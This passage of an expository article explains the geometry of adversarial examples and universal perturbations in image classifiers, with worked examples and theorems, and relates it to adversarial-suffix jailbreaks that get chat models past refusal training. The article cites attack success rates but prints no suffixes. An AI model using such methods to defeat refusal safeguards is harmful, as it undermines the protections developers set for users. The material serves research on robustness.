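# What decision-boundary geometry from vision explains about jailbreaks in language models

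## Background: classifiers, decision boundaries and refusal

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". A chat model takes text and returns a written reply. Both are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. They also fail in ways that look alike. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's label when added to almost any photograph. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes short strings of text that make a chat model answer many different requests it would otherwise refuse.

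The adversarial photographs have a geometric explanation, based on the shape of the surface that separates one label from another. Researchers have since described the jailbreak strings in similar terms, using directions and boundaries. Checking whether those terms fit requires some definitions from both fields.

### Images as points

A digital picture is a list of numbers, and those numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point. The handwritten digits in many early experiments have 784 pixels, so each digit is a point in a space with 784 axes, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so its space can easily have more than a hundred thousand axes. Distances and angles in these spaces work as they do on paper.

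The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k at the point x and returns the class with the highest score. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the geometric approach, describes this as dividing the space into regions, each with one label. The regions meet at the *decision boundary*, the set of points where the two highest scores are equal.

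A camera with two pixels is enough to show the rest. Let each pixel have a brightness between 0 and 10, and let there be two classes, day and night, with these scores:

f_day(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 10

f_night(x) = −x₁ − x₂ + 20

The day score minus the night score is F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 30. The label is "day" where F is positive and "night" where it is negative, and the boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 30. The picture (5, 5) scores 15 for day and 10 for night, so F is 5 and the label is "day".

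What is the smallest change that would make it "night"? For a linear classifier like this one, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the answer in closed form:

r(x) = −F(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the list of weights in F, which is (3, 4), and ‖w‖ is its length, √(9 + 16) = 5. So r(x) = −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). Adding this to the picture gives (4.4, 4.2), where both scores are 11.4, and a slightly longer step in the same direction changes the label to "night". The vector r(x) is the *minimal perturbation* of x, and its length, which is 1 here, is the distance from x to the boundary. It is perpendicular to the boundary, and this perpendicular direction is called the boundary's *normal*. A step of any length parallel to the boundary, in the direction (4, −3), leaves F at 5.

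Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. The length used so far is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. By that measure r(x) has size 0.8, and darkening both pixels by 5/7, or about 0.71, is a smaller change that also crosses the boundary. For real photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2016 capped their universal patterns at an l2 norm of 2,000 or an l∞ norm of 10, each 4 per cent of the average photograph's norm (about 50,000 and 250 respectively).

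In a deep network the boundary is curved, so the formula holds only for a flat approximation near the point. *DeepFool* therefore applies it repeatedly, recomputing the weights after each step. With a thousand classes, there is also a boundary with each rival class, and r(x) leads to the nearest one. The minimal perturbation still meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) builds its theory on this fact. Computing r(x) for a photograph therefore also gives the normal, and so the boundary's orientation, near that photograph.

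### One picture or all pictures

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network return the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made an adversarial example for every picture they tried on every network they studied, usually with a change too faint to see. The size of the change alone does not explain the errors. When they covered digits with random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

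*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. The score changes most when every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score then changes by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed. Random noise has no such effect, because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when each pixel could move by a quarter of the range from black to white.

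The attack in that experiment used one pattern, because a linear classifier has the same weights everywhere. It added the pattern to every 3 and subtracted it from every 7. The perturbations for the two-pixel camera also lie along one direction. The picture (8, 4) has F = 10 and r(x) = (−1.2, −1.6), which is twice the perturbation found for (5, 5). Adding this larger perturbation to (5, 5) gives (3.8, 3.4), where F is −5 and the label is "night". A single fixed vector therefore works on every day picture close enough to the line, but it pushes night pictures deeper into the night region. For example, it moves (4, 2) from F = −10 to F = −20. The 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues makes the same point in general. If the two classes are equally common, one fixed vector can fool a linear two-class classifier on only half the inputs, though an attacker who can move either forwards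 or backwards along a fixed direction can fool it on all of them.

Attacks on a classifier can be input-specific or universal. An input-specific attack computes a new perturbation for each picture, and r(x) is the purest example. A *universal perturbation* is a single short vector v, chosen in advance, that satisfies ‖v‖ ≤ ξ for some cap ξ and changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of all pictures. Its *fooling rate* is the share of pictures whose label it changes.

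Such vectors are unsurprising for a linear classifier but surprising for a deep network, because the definition of r(x) does not require two photographs to have similar minimal perturbations. The boundary could have a different orientation near each of them. Perturbations computed for a single photograph tend not to be universal. When a universal perturbation does exist, the boundary near very different photographs must have something in common, and the geometric theories are attempts to describe that shared structure.

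### How a chat model computes a reply

A chat model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, called an *embedding*, in a table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020).

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's *activation*. Like a picture, an activation is a point in a space with many dimensions.

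A layer does its work in two steps. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, token i goes from xᵢ to x̃ᵢ and then to its new value xᵢ′:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first step, *attention*, mixes in information from the token itself and all earlier tokens. The second, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the standard design this way, although current models vary the details of both steps. Attention is therefore the only way one token can affect another. *Sightline* (2026), which traces how data flows through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact but notes that some hybrid models replace some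 of their attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between tokens.

After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. It then picks the next token, appends it to the input and repeats the process. In this narrow sense, a chat model is also a classifier, with one class per vocabulary entry.

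Chat software wraps the user's message in fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's reply starts. The *chat-template tokens* are the ones between the end of the message and the start of the reply. These tokens and their embeddings are the same in every conversation. If the activation of the last template token differs between two conversations, the difference must (apart from any effect of position) have come through attention from the text before it. Prompts vary in length, but the activation at that token represents each prompt as a point in the same space, which makes them convenient to compare geometrically.

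Each token also attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text appended to a request cannot change the request's activations. It can affect only the rest of the appended text, the template tokens that follow and the reply.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

A *refusal* is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, often opening with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Models first learn to predict text from the internet, which contains much objectionable material. Developers then train them further to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues group their models by how developers did this further training. They fine-tuned one group on sample conversations, some of which contain suitable refusals. They trained the other with preference optimisation, which raises the probability of replies that raters prefer over the alternatives. Chat models in both groups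 refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in a standard test set.

Both methods shift the weights until refusing words become the likely continuation of certain prompts, but neither adds a rule or an output labelled "refuse". Researchers decide afterwards whether a reply was a refusal, by searching it for stock phrases or by giving it to a second model to judge. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that agreed with human raters 98.65 per cent of the time. This complicates the comparison with images. An image classifier computes the scores that define its boundary, whereas a chat model recognisably refuses or complies but has no built-in score for the two behaviours, so researchers have to construct one before they can speak of a boundary between them.

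A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People write the older kind in ordinary language, describing a scenario or role in which the forbidden answer would seem appropriate. An *adversarial suffix* is a short run of tokens, found by computer search, that is added after the user's unchanged request. It is usually gibberish to a human reader.

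Suffixes can also be input-specific or universal, and the drop in success from using a universal one varies greatly between models. Arditi and colleagues list *attack success rates*, the share of test requests with which the attacked model complied, for two families of open models from 2023, Llama-2 and Qwen. On Llama-2 70B, suffixes that the search fitted to each request succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and suffixes meant for all requests succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time. On Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.5 and 73.3 per cent. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time on Qwen 7B and never on Llama-2 70B. These models are old now, and their rates are no guide to those of current models.

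The distinction between the two kinds is also less clear than it is for images. Ball and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request, then tried it on other requests to the same model. Many suffixes worked on those too. Some failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others, which cannot happen with r(x), because r(x) by definition changes the label of its own image. A suffix that works on many requests it was not optimised for is a *universal suffix*, even if no one intended to make one.

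In one respect, refusal looks like an easier case than image classification. The fixed vector in the two-pixel camera example changed the classification of only the day pictures, but someone attacking a chat model only needs to cross the boundary in one direction, from refusal to compliance. The analogy is otherwise weaker, because an image perturbation changes every pixel a little, whereas a suffix adds tokens to the end of a text and leaves the existing ones alone, and tokens can't be changed by small amounts. In their 2020 survey, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expected most of the geometric findings to carry over to language in principle, but thought their relevance would probably depend on whether a distance such as the l2 norm makes sense for some internal representation of text. Activations are the obvious candidate. If distances between them are meaningful, and if refusal has something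 like a boundary there, does the explanation that worked for images hold for refusal?

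## Universal perturbations and shared normal directions

The geometric account of image classifiers grew out of one unexpected finding. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a universal perturbation for each of six well-known networks that sorted pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Largely the same group then tried twice to explain the result. Their first explanation treated the boundary as flat near each photograph and accounted for only part of the result.

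### Two conditions and an algorithm

In symbols, with k(x) for the label of photograph x and μ for the distribution that natural photographs come from, a universal perturbation v has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The subscript p specifies the norm, and δ is the share of photographs that may keep their labels. Neither condition depends on the correct label. A photograph that the network already mislabels still counts as fooled if v changes its label, even if the new label is correct.

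To find such a vector, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built it up from minimal perturbations:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set X of sample photographs. The main experiments used 10,000, about ten per class.
2. Take the next photograph xᵢ and check whether v already changes its label. If it does, move on.
3. If it does not, compute the shortest extra step Δvᵢ that carries xᵢ + v across the boundary.
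4. Add that step to v. If the sum breaks the cap ξ, replace it with the nearest vector that respects the cap.
5. After a full pass through X, measure the share of X that v fools. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

Step 3 runs the *DeepFool* calculation from the shifted photograph instead of the original. The step it finds is only approximately the shortest. The algorithm looks for a v that fits under the cap, not the smallest possible one. A step that fools one photograph can undo the effect of v on earlier ones, because nothing in the procedure prevents this.

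The algorithm never finishes on the two-pixel camera. The day picture (5, 5) sets v to (−0.6, −0.8). With that v added, the day picture (8, 4) still has F = 5, so the algorithm adds the same step again, and v becomes (−1.2, −1.6). Adding this v to the night picture (4, 2) gives F = −20. The shortest step back to the boundary is (2.4, 3.2), which changes v to (1.2, 1.6). This v fools the night picture but neither of the day pictures. The second pass reverses v again, and the algorithm repeats this cycle forever.

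With 1,000 classes and a boundary free to take any orientation near each photograph, one might expect the same tug-of-war on a much larger scale. The deep networks gave way easily instead. These are the fooling rates, in per cent, that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on 50,000 photographs that the algorithm had not used:

| Network | l2 norm at most 2,000 | l∞ norm at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
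| CaffeNet | 85.6 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 87.0 | 93.7 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5 | 84.0 |

The fooling rates on the sample set X were within 2.4 points of those on new photographs, so the patterns were not merely fitted to the photographs in X. For GoogLeNet, even a pattern computed from only 500 photographs, half the number of classes, fooled the network on more than 30 per cent of new photographs.

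That last figure has not held up well, but the point behind it has. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, list only 16 per cent for the 2016 algorithm on GoogLeNet with 500 photographs, while their own method reached 88 per cent from a sample of that size. A few hundred photographs are therefore enough to reveal most of what the photographs have in common.

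A network can also have more than one universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on GoogLeNet five times, with X in a different order each time, they got five patterns that looked alike but had normalised inner products of at most 0.1. This value is the cosine of the angle between two patterns, so any two were at least 84 degrees apart. Any explanation therefore has to allow for many universal perturbations that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

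At the same l∞ cap of 10, Zhang and colleagues report an average fooling rate over five older networks of 82 per cent for the 2016 algorithm and 96 per cent for their own. The networks in the table are now dated, but universal perturbations also work on newer models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP encoders, which are trained to match pictures with captions and supply the visual part of many models that answer questions about images. They applied one pattern, with an l∞ cap of 12, to nine encoders that had not been used to make it. Averaged over eight sets of pictures, the encoders lost 76 per cent of their original accuracy. The effect on complete vision-language models varied much more. BLIP2's captioning score fell by 64 per cent on a standard set of photographs, while MiniGPT-4 lost only 4 per cent of its accuracy on a set of questions about pictures.

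### How long random noise has to be

A large enough change to a photograph will fool any network, so a universal perturbation is interesting only if it is much smaller than the random noise needed to fool the same network. Random noise is the natural comparison because it is also a fixed pattern chosen without regard to the photograph.

Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat, with unit normal n, and the photograph lies at distance D from it. A step of length t along a unit vector u brings the photograph t(u·n) closer to the boundary. If u is a random direction in d dimensions, u·n is typically about 1/√d in size, because the squares of u's d components add up to 1 and are equal on average. A random step is therefore nearly parallel to the boundary and typically has to be about √d · D long to cross it.

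Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved this relation, up to constant factors, for boundaries that are flat or bend only slightly, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They also proved a version for an attacker who can search for the best step for each photograph, but only inside a random subspace with m dimensions (a flat slice through the origin, such as a plane in ordinary space). That attacker needs a step of length about √(d/m) · D. On four combinations of network and dataset, the average lengths they measured were at most 10 per cent above this prediction, even with m as low as a hundredth of d.

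The ImageNet networks took images of roughly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so d is about 150,000 and √d is about 390. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d · D at about 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs, which makes a typical D about 51. A pattern with an l2 norm of 2,000 is therefore about 39 times as long as the distance it has to cover, whereas random noise has to be about 390 times as long.

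D is somewhat uncertain. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary for CaffeNet was 0.27 per cent of the photograph's norm. For a photograph of average norm, that is about 135. If D were that large, the universal pattern would be only 15 times as long as D. The two figures need not conflict, since a minority of photographs far from any boundary can raise the average well above the typical value. But the factor of 39 is best treated as accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

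Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested several kinds of pattern on CaffeNet, all scaled to an l2 norm of 2,000, so the comparison does not depend on the unit. The universal perturbation changed the network's label for 85 per cent of photographs, while random vectors changed it for 10 per cent. If every photograph were at distance 51 from the boundary, one would expect random vectors to change fewer than 10 per cent of labels, because noise of this size typically moves a photograph only about 5 units towards or away from the boundary. The photographs whose labels changed under random noise were presumably already very close to a boundary.

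They also tried a perturbation computed for one random photograph, the sum of the perturbations for all the photographs in X, and the average ImageNet picture. All three did far worse than the universal perturbation at comparable norms. The sum's poor performance suggests that the minimal perturbations of different photographs don't mostly point the same way. If they did, adding them up should have given something close to a universal perturbation.

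The gap between 85 and 10 per cent shows that the boundary's normals near different photographs must be related, even if they do not all point the same way. If the boundary's orientation near one photograph had nothing to do with its orientation near any other, a fixed vector v would be no better than a random direction for nearly all of them, however carefully anyone chose it. The best universal perturbation would then be about as long as random noise, around 20,000, but the actual patterns were ten times shorter.

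### Measuring what the normals share

Dividing the minimal perturbation r(x) by its length gives the unit normal near x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these normals for n photographs on CaffeNet and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The *singular values* of N measure how its columns are spread over different directions. If the columns are n₁ to nₙ, the first singular vector is the unit vector u that maximizes (u·n₁)² + … + (u·nₙ)², and the first singular value is the square root of that maximum. Each later pair comes from the same search, restricted to directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The squares of the singular values add up to n. For a linear two-class classifier such as the two-pixel camera, all the normals lie along one line, so the square of the first singular value is n and the other singular values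 are zero. For random columns in a space with very many dimensions, the total is spread over many singular values, which fall slowly.

CaffeNet was between these extremes. Its singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix with random columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that most of the normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

They then tested whether this subspace was related to universal perturbations. They drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to photographs that had not contributed to N. It fooled the network on nearly 38 per cent of them. The baseline is the 10 per cent for ordinary noise, because a random vector from a *random* 100-dimensional subspace is ordinary noise. Restricting a random vector to the subspace they found therefore almost quadruples the fooling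 rate.

The subspace also accounts for some of the other findings. A few hundred photographs are enough to estimate 100 directions reasonably well, which would explain why small samples are so effective. A 100-dimensional space can also contain many different solutions, since two random unit vectors in it typically have an inner product of about 0.1 in magnitude.

The shared subspace explains the fooling rate less well. A random direction from the subspace had a fooling rate of 38 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the direction the algorithm found. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the gap to the algorithm's search for the best direction, and claimed only that the subspace was part of the reason for universal perturbations. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the explanation as "partially supported" by the singular values.

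*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) also finds shared directions, but uses the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers instead of its decision boundary. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that shows how strongly each unit in the layer responds to a small change in each pixel. Its leading singular vectors are the input changes that the layer amplifies most. Using only 64 photographs, Khrulkov and Oseledets built patterns from these vectors that fooled the network on more than 60 per cent of 50,000 photographs.

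Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the singular-value test on handwritten digits. On an ordinary network, the singular values again fell quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on 36 per cent of digits on average. They also tested a network trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. Its singular values fell more slowly, and the fooling rate was 1.7 per cent.

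The shared directions and the universal perturbations seem to disappear together in this experiment, but it does not cleanly show that one depends on the other. A network trained to withstand changes of a given size should resist *any* vector of that size, whether or not the normals to its decision boundary share a subspace, so the drop to 1.7 per cent is weak evidence by itself. The slower fall of the singular values is better evidence. Gupta and colleagues also filled their matrix with one-step approximations to adversarial perturbations, which are not exact normals.

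Singular values can show that the normals lie along a few common axes, but not which way they point along those axes. An attacker with one fixed vector needs to know both. Singular values depend on the squares of inner products, and squaring removes the sign, so reversing half of the columns of N would leave every singular value unchanged.

### The theorem for flat boundaries

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the observation about normals into a theorem. They assumed a flat model of the boundary near each photograph. Under this model, the boundary near x is the plane of points x + v for which

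r(x)·v = ‖r(x)‖²

The point x + v reaches the plane when v's component along the normal equals the distance from x to the boundary. If |r(x)·v| is smaller than ‖r(x)‖², both x + v and x − v stay inside a stripe around x. If it is larger, one of them lands beyond the plane, and the model assumes that the label then changes for v or for −v, as long as v is no longer than some length ρ. Linear classifiers satisfy this assumption everywhere. Other classifiers can satisfy it if the region with x's label does not extend past the plane near x.

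To keep the formulas simple, the theorem also sets ‖r(x)‖ = 1 for every photograph, so all lengths are in units of the distance to the boundary. Here ξ measures how far the normals stick out of the shared subspace, although in the definition of a universal perturbation it was the cap on size.

**Theorem 1.** Let S be a subspace with m dimensions such that, for almost every photograph x, the projection of r(x) onto S has length at least 1 − ξ. Suppose that the flat model holds up to the length

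ρ = √(e·m) / ( δ(1 − ξ) )

where e ≈ 2.718. Then there is a vector v, no longer than ρ, such that for a share of at least 1 − δ of photographs, either v or −v changes the label.

Random noise has to grow with √d, where d is the number of pixels, but a vector from the shared subspace only has to grow with √m, where m is the dimension of that subspace.

The proof is short, and it uses chance to establish that something exists. Draw v at random from all the vectors of length ρ in S, and fix one photograph x. By the flat model, v or −v changes the label of x if |r(x)·v| ≥ 1. The part of r(x) that sticks out of S is perpendicular to v and contributes nothing to the product. The part inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. So it is enough if v/ρ, which is a random unit vector in S, has a component of at least

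1 / ( ρ(1 − ξ) ) = δ / √(e·m)

in size along the direction of that part. In m dimensions a typical component is about 1/√m, which is considerably larger than this. A standard lemma on random projections, the same one that Fawzi and colleagues used for random noise, makes this precise: the component falls short with a probability of at most δ.

A random v therefore changes each photograph's label with probability at least 1 − δ, so the expected share of photographs it fools, with either sign, is also at least 1 − δ. An average cannot be higher than all of its values, so at least one particular v fools a share of 1 − δ or more.

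For a worked example, take m = 100, to match the 100 singular vectors, and δ = 0.2, for a fooling rate of 80 per cent. Let all the normals lie exactly in S, so that ξ = 0. Then

ρ = √(2.718 × 100) / 0.2 ≈ 16.5 / 0.2 ≈ 82

A vector 82 times as long as the distance to the boundary is thus guaranteed to change the labels of the required share of photographs when it is either added or subtracted. Random noise must be about 390 times as long as that distance, while the universal perturbations of 2016 were about 39 times as long. The theorem therefore accounts for much of the gap between random noise and the perturbations the algorithm found, but not all of it. The value of ρ also depends considerably on the assumptions. It rises to 118 if the normals have a projection of only 0.7 onto S, and to 165 if 90 per cent of photographs must change their labels.

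Part of the excess comes from the lemma, which is simple but gives a loose bound. In 100 dimensions, one component of a random unit vector follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its size exceeds 0.025 about 80 per cent of the time. A length of 1/0.025, or about 40, would therefore be enough. This is close to the observed 39 only by accident, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the cap of 2,000 by hand to keep the pattern faint. The two numbers also describe different things, since one belongs to a direction and the other to a vector.

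### A direction is not yet a vector

The theorem gives what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a *universal direction*. The attacker can choose whether to add v to each photograph or subtract it. With a universal perturbation in the original sense, the same v must be added to every photograph.

The weaker notion is natural for flat boundaries because a vector with a fixed sign may work on only one of the two classes, as in the two-pixel camera, where m = 1. A theorem that assumes only that the normals lie near S has to allow for such cases, so it can guarantee only half the fooling rate for a fixed vector. If v and −v between them fool 80 per cent of photographs, the better of the two fools at least 40 per cent.

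If the normals all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace and each photograph were 51 units from its boundary plane, a random vector of norm 2,000 from that subspace, added with a fixed sign, should carry about 40 per cent of photographs across their planes. The measured rate in the singular-value experiment was nearly 38 per cent. This agreement should not be given much weight, since the normals do not all lie inside the span of the first 100 singular vectors and the distances vary. With the longer distance of 135 units, the same calculation gives 25 per cent. Still, flat boundaries with shared normal directions seem to be roughly the right explanation for what a *random* vector from the subspace can do.

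They do not explain how a single vector can fool a classifier on 85 per cent of photographs. For that, the normals would need to agree in sign as well as axis, or the boundary would need some other feature that made both v and −v effective. The normals can agree in sign even for a linear classifier if there are many classes. A vector that raises the score of one class moves photographs from all the other classes towards it, and there are signs that universal perturbations favour a few dominant labels. Theorem 1 does not use this because it considers only the nearest boundary and treats both sides of it alike.

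Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised a different objection to their own theorem, about the size of m. For a linear classifier with L classes, every normal is the difference between two classes' weight vectors, and these differences span L − 1 dimensions. With ten classes of handwritten digits, m is 9 and the theorem gives a length of 25 for δ = 0.2. This is barely better than random noise, which needs a length of 28 with 784 pixels, so the theorem improves much on noise only when there are far more pixels than classes. ImageNet, with about 150,000 pixel values and 1,000 classes, meets that condition. But they noted that in deep networks the normals typically spread over more dimensions than there are classes. Even m = 1,000 gives a length of 261, nearly seven times the observed one. They concluded that the flat model only partly explains the weakness of deep networks.

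This objection is not conclusive. The theorem gives only an upper bound, and a bound that is too high does not rule out much shorter universal perturbations under the same assumptions. It would be useful to know how much flatness helps an attacker in practice.

Gupta and colleagues removed the nonlinear steps from five ImageNet networks, reducing each to a single matrix, and used the matrix to compute a pattern for each class. Adding the matching class pattern to each photograph fooled the networks on between 34 and 52 per cent of photographs at an l∞ cap of 10. For CaffeNet the rate was 47 per cent, whereas the 2016 algorithm had reached 93 per cent at the same cap with one pattern for all classes. So a purely linear account reproduces about half of the effect, even when it uses the class of each photograph.

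However, when Gupta and colleagues linearised VGG-16 around each photograph separately and computed a new perturbation each time, they fooled the network on 99 per cent of photographs. A flat approximation is evidently good enough for attacking one photograph at a time, but it works less well when one vector has to fool the network on all of them.

The clearest evidence that treating the boundary as flat is not enough comes from the 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They drew random vectors of equal length from two subspaces of the input space of LeNet, a small network trained on ten classes of tiny photographs. One subspace was spanned by the normals, as in the singular-value experiment, and the other by directions along which the boundary bends towards the photographs. Vectors from the second subspace fooled the network on nearly 85 per cent of new photographs, about as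 many as the 2016 algorithm did, while vectors from the first fooled it on fewer. Both sets of vectors were random, so a better search cannot explain the difference.

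## Curvature of the boundary: flat in most directions, bent in a few

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Three years later Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that universal perturbations work, "on the contrary", because the decision boundary is highly curved. Both claims can be true because a boundary can be nearly flat over a short step and strongly curved over a longer one. Goodfellow and colleagues were explaining a short step computed for one picture, whereas a universal perturbation is many times longer and has to work on most pictures at once.

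### Flat enough for a straight step

In a linear classifier, many tiny changes to pixels add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. If so, an attacker should only need to compute once how the network's error changes with each pixel, then move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error, without tracing the shape of the boundary.

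This single straight step made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits when ε was a quarter of the range from black to white. A similar network misclassified 87 per cent of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. If the boundary bent sharply near the pictures, a step in a direction computed at the original picture would often fail to cross it.

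Random noise has little effect because the changes it makes to a near-linear score mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise also gave little protection. Networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9 per cent after training on adversarial digits.

The √(d/m) rule for noise in a random subspace, from the 2016 analysis by Fawzi and colleagues, requires the boundary to be sufficiently flat. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. For a photograph at distance D from the boundary, the rule requires κ·D to be below roughly 0.2·m/d.

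In a random subspace with m dimensions, the attacker travels about √(d/m)·D, nearly parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with curvature κ deviates from a flat one by about κt²/2. The condition therefore means that the rule holds if the boundary deviates from a flat one by at most 0.1·D over the whole step.

Computing κ is very hard in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the normal and a random direction. The curves in one set of slices were gentle enough to meet the condition with m as low as a thousandth of d. But a random slice would almost never reveal a boundary that bends sharply in only a few directions, so the plots do not rule out the kind of boundary the 2017 theorem requires.

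### Principal curvature

Finding such directions takes a definition of curvature along one direction at a time. Let z = x + r(x) be the boundary point nearest to photograph x. Let G be the nearest rival's score minus the score of the photograph's own class, so that G is negative at x and zero at z. The gradient ∇G(z) lists the slopes of G at z and points along the normal. The *Hessian* H is the table of all second derivatives of G at z. For a unit vector v parallel to the boundary at z, the curvature is

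κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇G(z)‖

The numerator is the rate at which the slope of G changes along v. Doubling every score would double the numerator without moving the boundary, and dividing by the length of the gradient cancels this. The result has magnitude 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at z in the plane of v and the normal. It is positive if the boundary curves towards the photograph on either side of z, and negative if it curves away.

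The *principal curvatures* are the extreme values of κ(z, v). The first, κ₁, is the largest over all directions v, and the direction that attains it is v₁. The second is the largest over the directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on, up to d − 1 of them. Along any other direction the curvature is a weighted average:

κ(z, v) = κ₁(v·v₁)² + κ₂(v·v₂)² + … + κ_{d−1}(v·v_{d−1})²

For a random v, each weight is 1/(d − 1) on average. The expected curvature along a random direction is therefore the unweighted mean of the principal curvatures, and a few large values barely change it. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 pixel values, so if 50 principal curvatures were 1 and the rest were 0, the mean would be only 0.016.

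Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs on two small networks, LeNet and NiN. The large majority were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the distribution was skewed toward negative values.

They then checked whether different photographs share the curved directions. They extracted a common set from the most curved directions at 100 training photographs. At 1,000 new photographs, the boundary bent far more along these shared directions than along random ones. (Their measure ignores the sign of the bend.) Noise confined to the first 200 shared directions changed many more labels than equally strong noise outside them. About 0.6 of the length of the minimal perturbations lay in the subspace spanned by the shared directions,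 compared with 0.25 for random vectors and 0.1 for the difference between two photographs.

In their 2020 survey, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute networks' resistance to random noise to the many near-zero curvatures, and universal perturbations to the few shared curved directions. They caution in a footnote that a curved boundary is not in general easier to cross than a flat one, because how easily a network can be fooled on a single picture depends on the picture's distance from the boundary. Connecting curvature with a *fixed* vector therefore requires a further argument.

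### A sideways step

The argument needs only two dimensions. Suppose a photograph x lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and a step v of length t starts at x and runs perpendicular to the boundary's normal. If the boundary is flat, the step runs parallel to it and never crosses it, however large t is.

Now let the boundary curl towards x. In the model that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in their proof, x + v lies across the boundary when

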